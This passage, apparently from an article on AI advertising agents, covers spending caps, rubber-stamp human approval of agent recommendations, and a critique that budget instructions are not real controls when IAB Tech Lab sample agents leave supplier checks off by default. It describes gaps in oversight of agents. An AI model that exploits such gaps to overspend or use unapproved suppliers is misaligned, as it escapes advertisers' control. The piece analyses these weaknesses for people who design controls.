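Bayer did not disclose the size of its caps. Besides limiting spending, they are meant to keep agents from relying so heavily on familiar data suppliers that the company can't test new ones.

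Having a person approve every change is affordable, but the approval can become a formality. If an agent recommends 200 changes a day and each takes two minutes to check, a reviewer needs six hours and 40 minutes, which costs $100 at $15 an hour. After approving the first 150, the reviewer may not read the rest closely.

Brinsa (2026), in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, accepts that Harden is sincere but asks whether the software enforces what she says. In IAB Tech Lab's sample agents, that depends on the settings. Publishers have to turn on order approval, and the buyer's agent can reject suppliers the advertiser hasn't approved, but that check is off by default.
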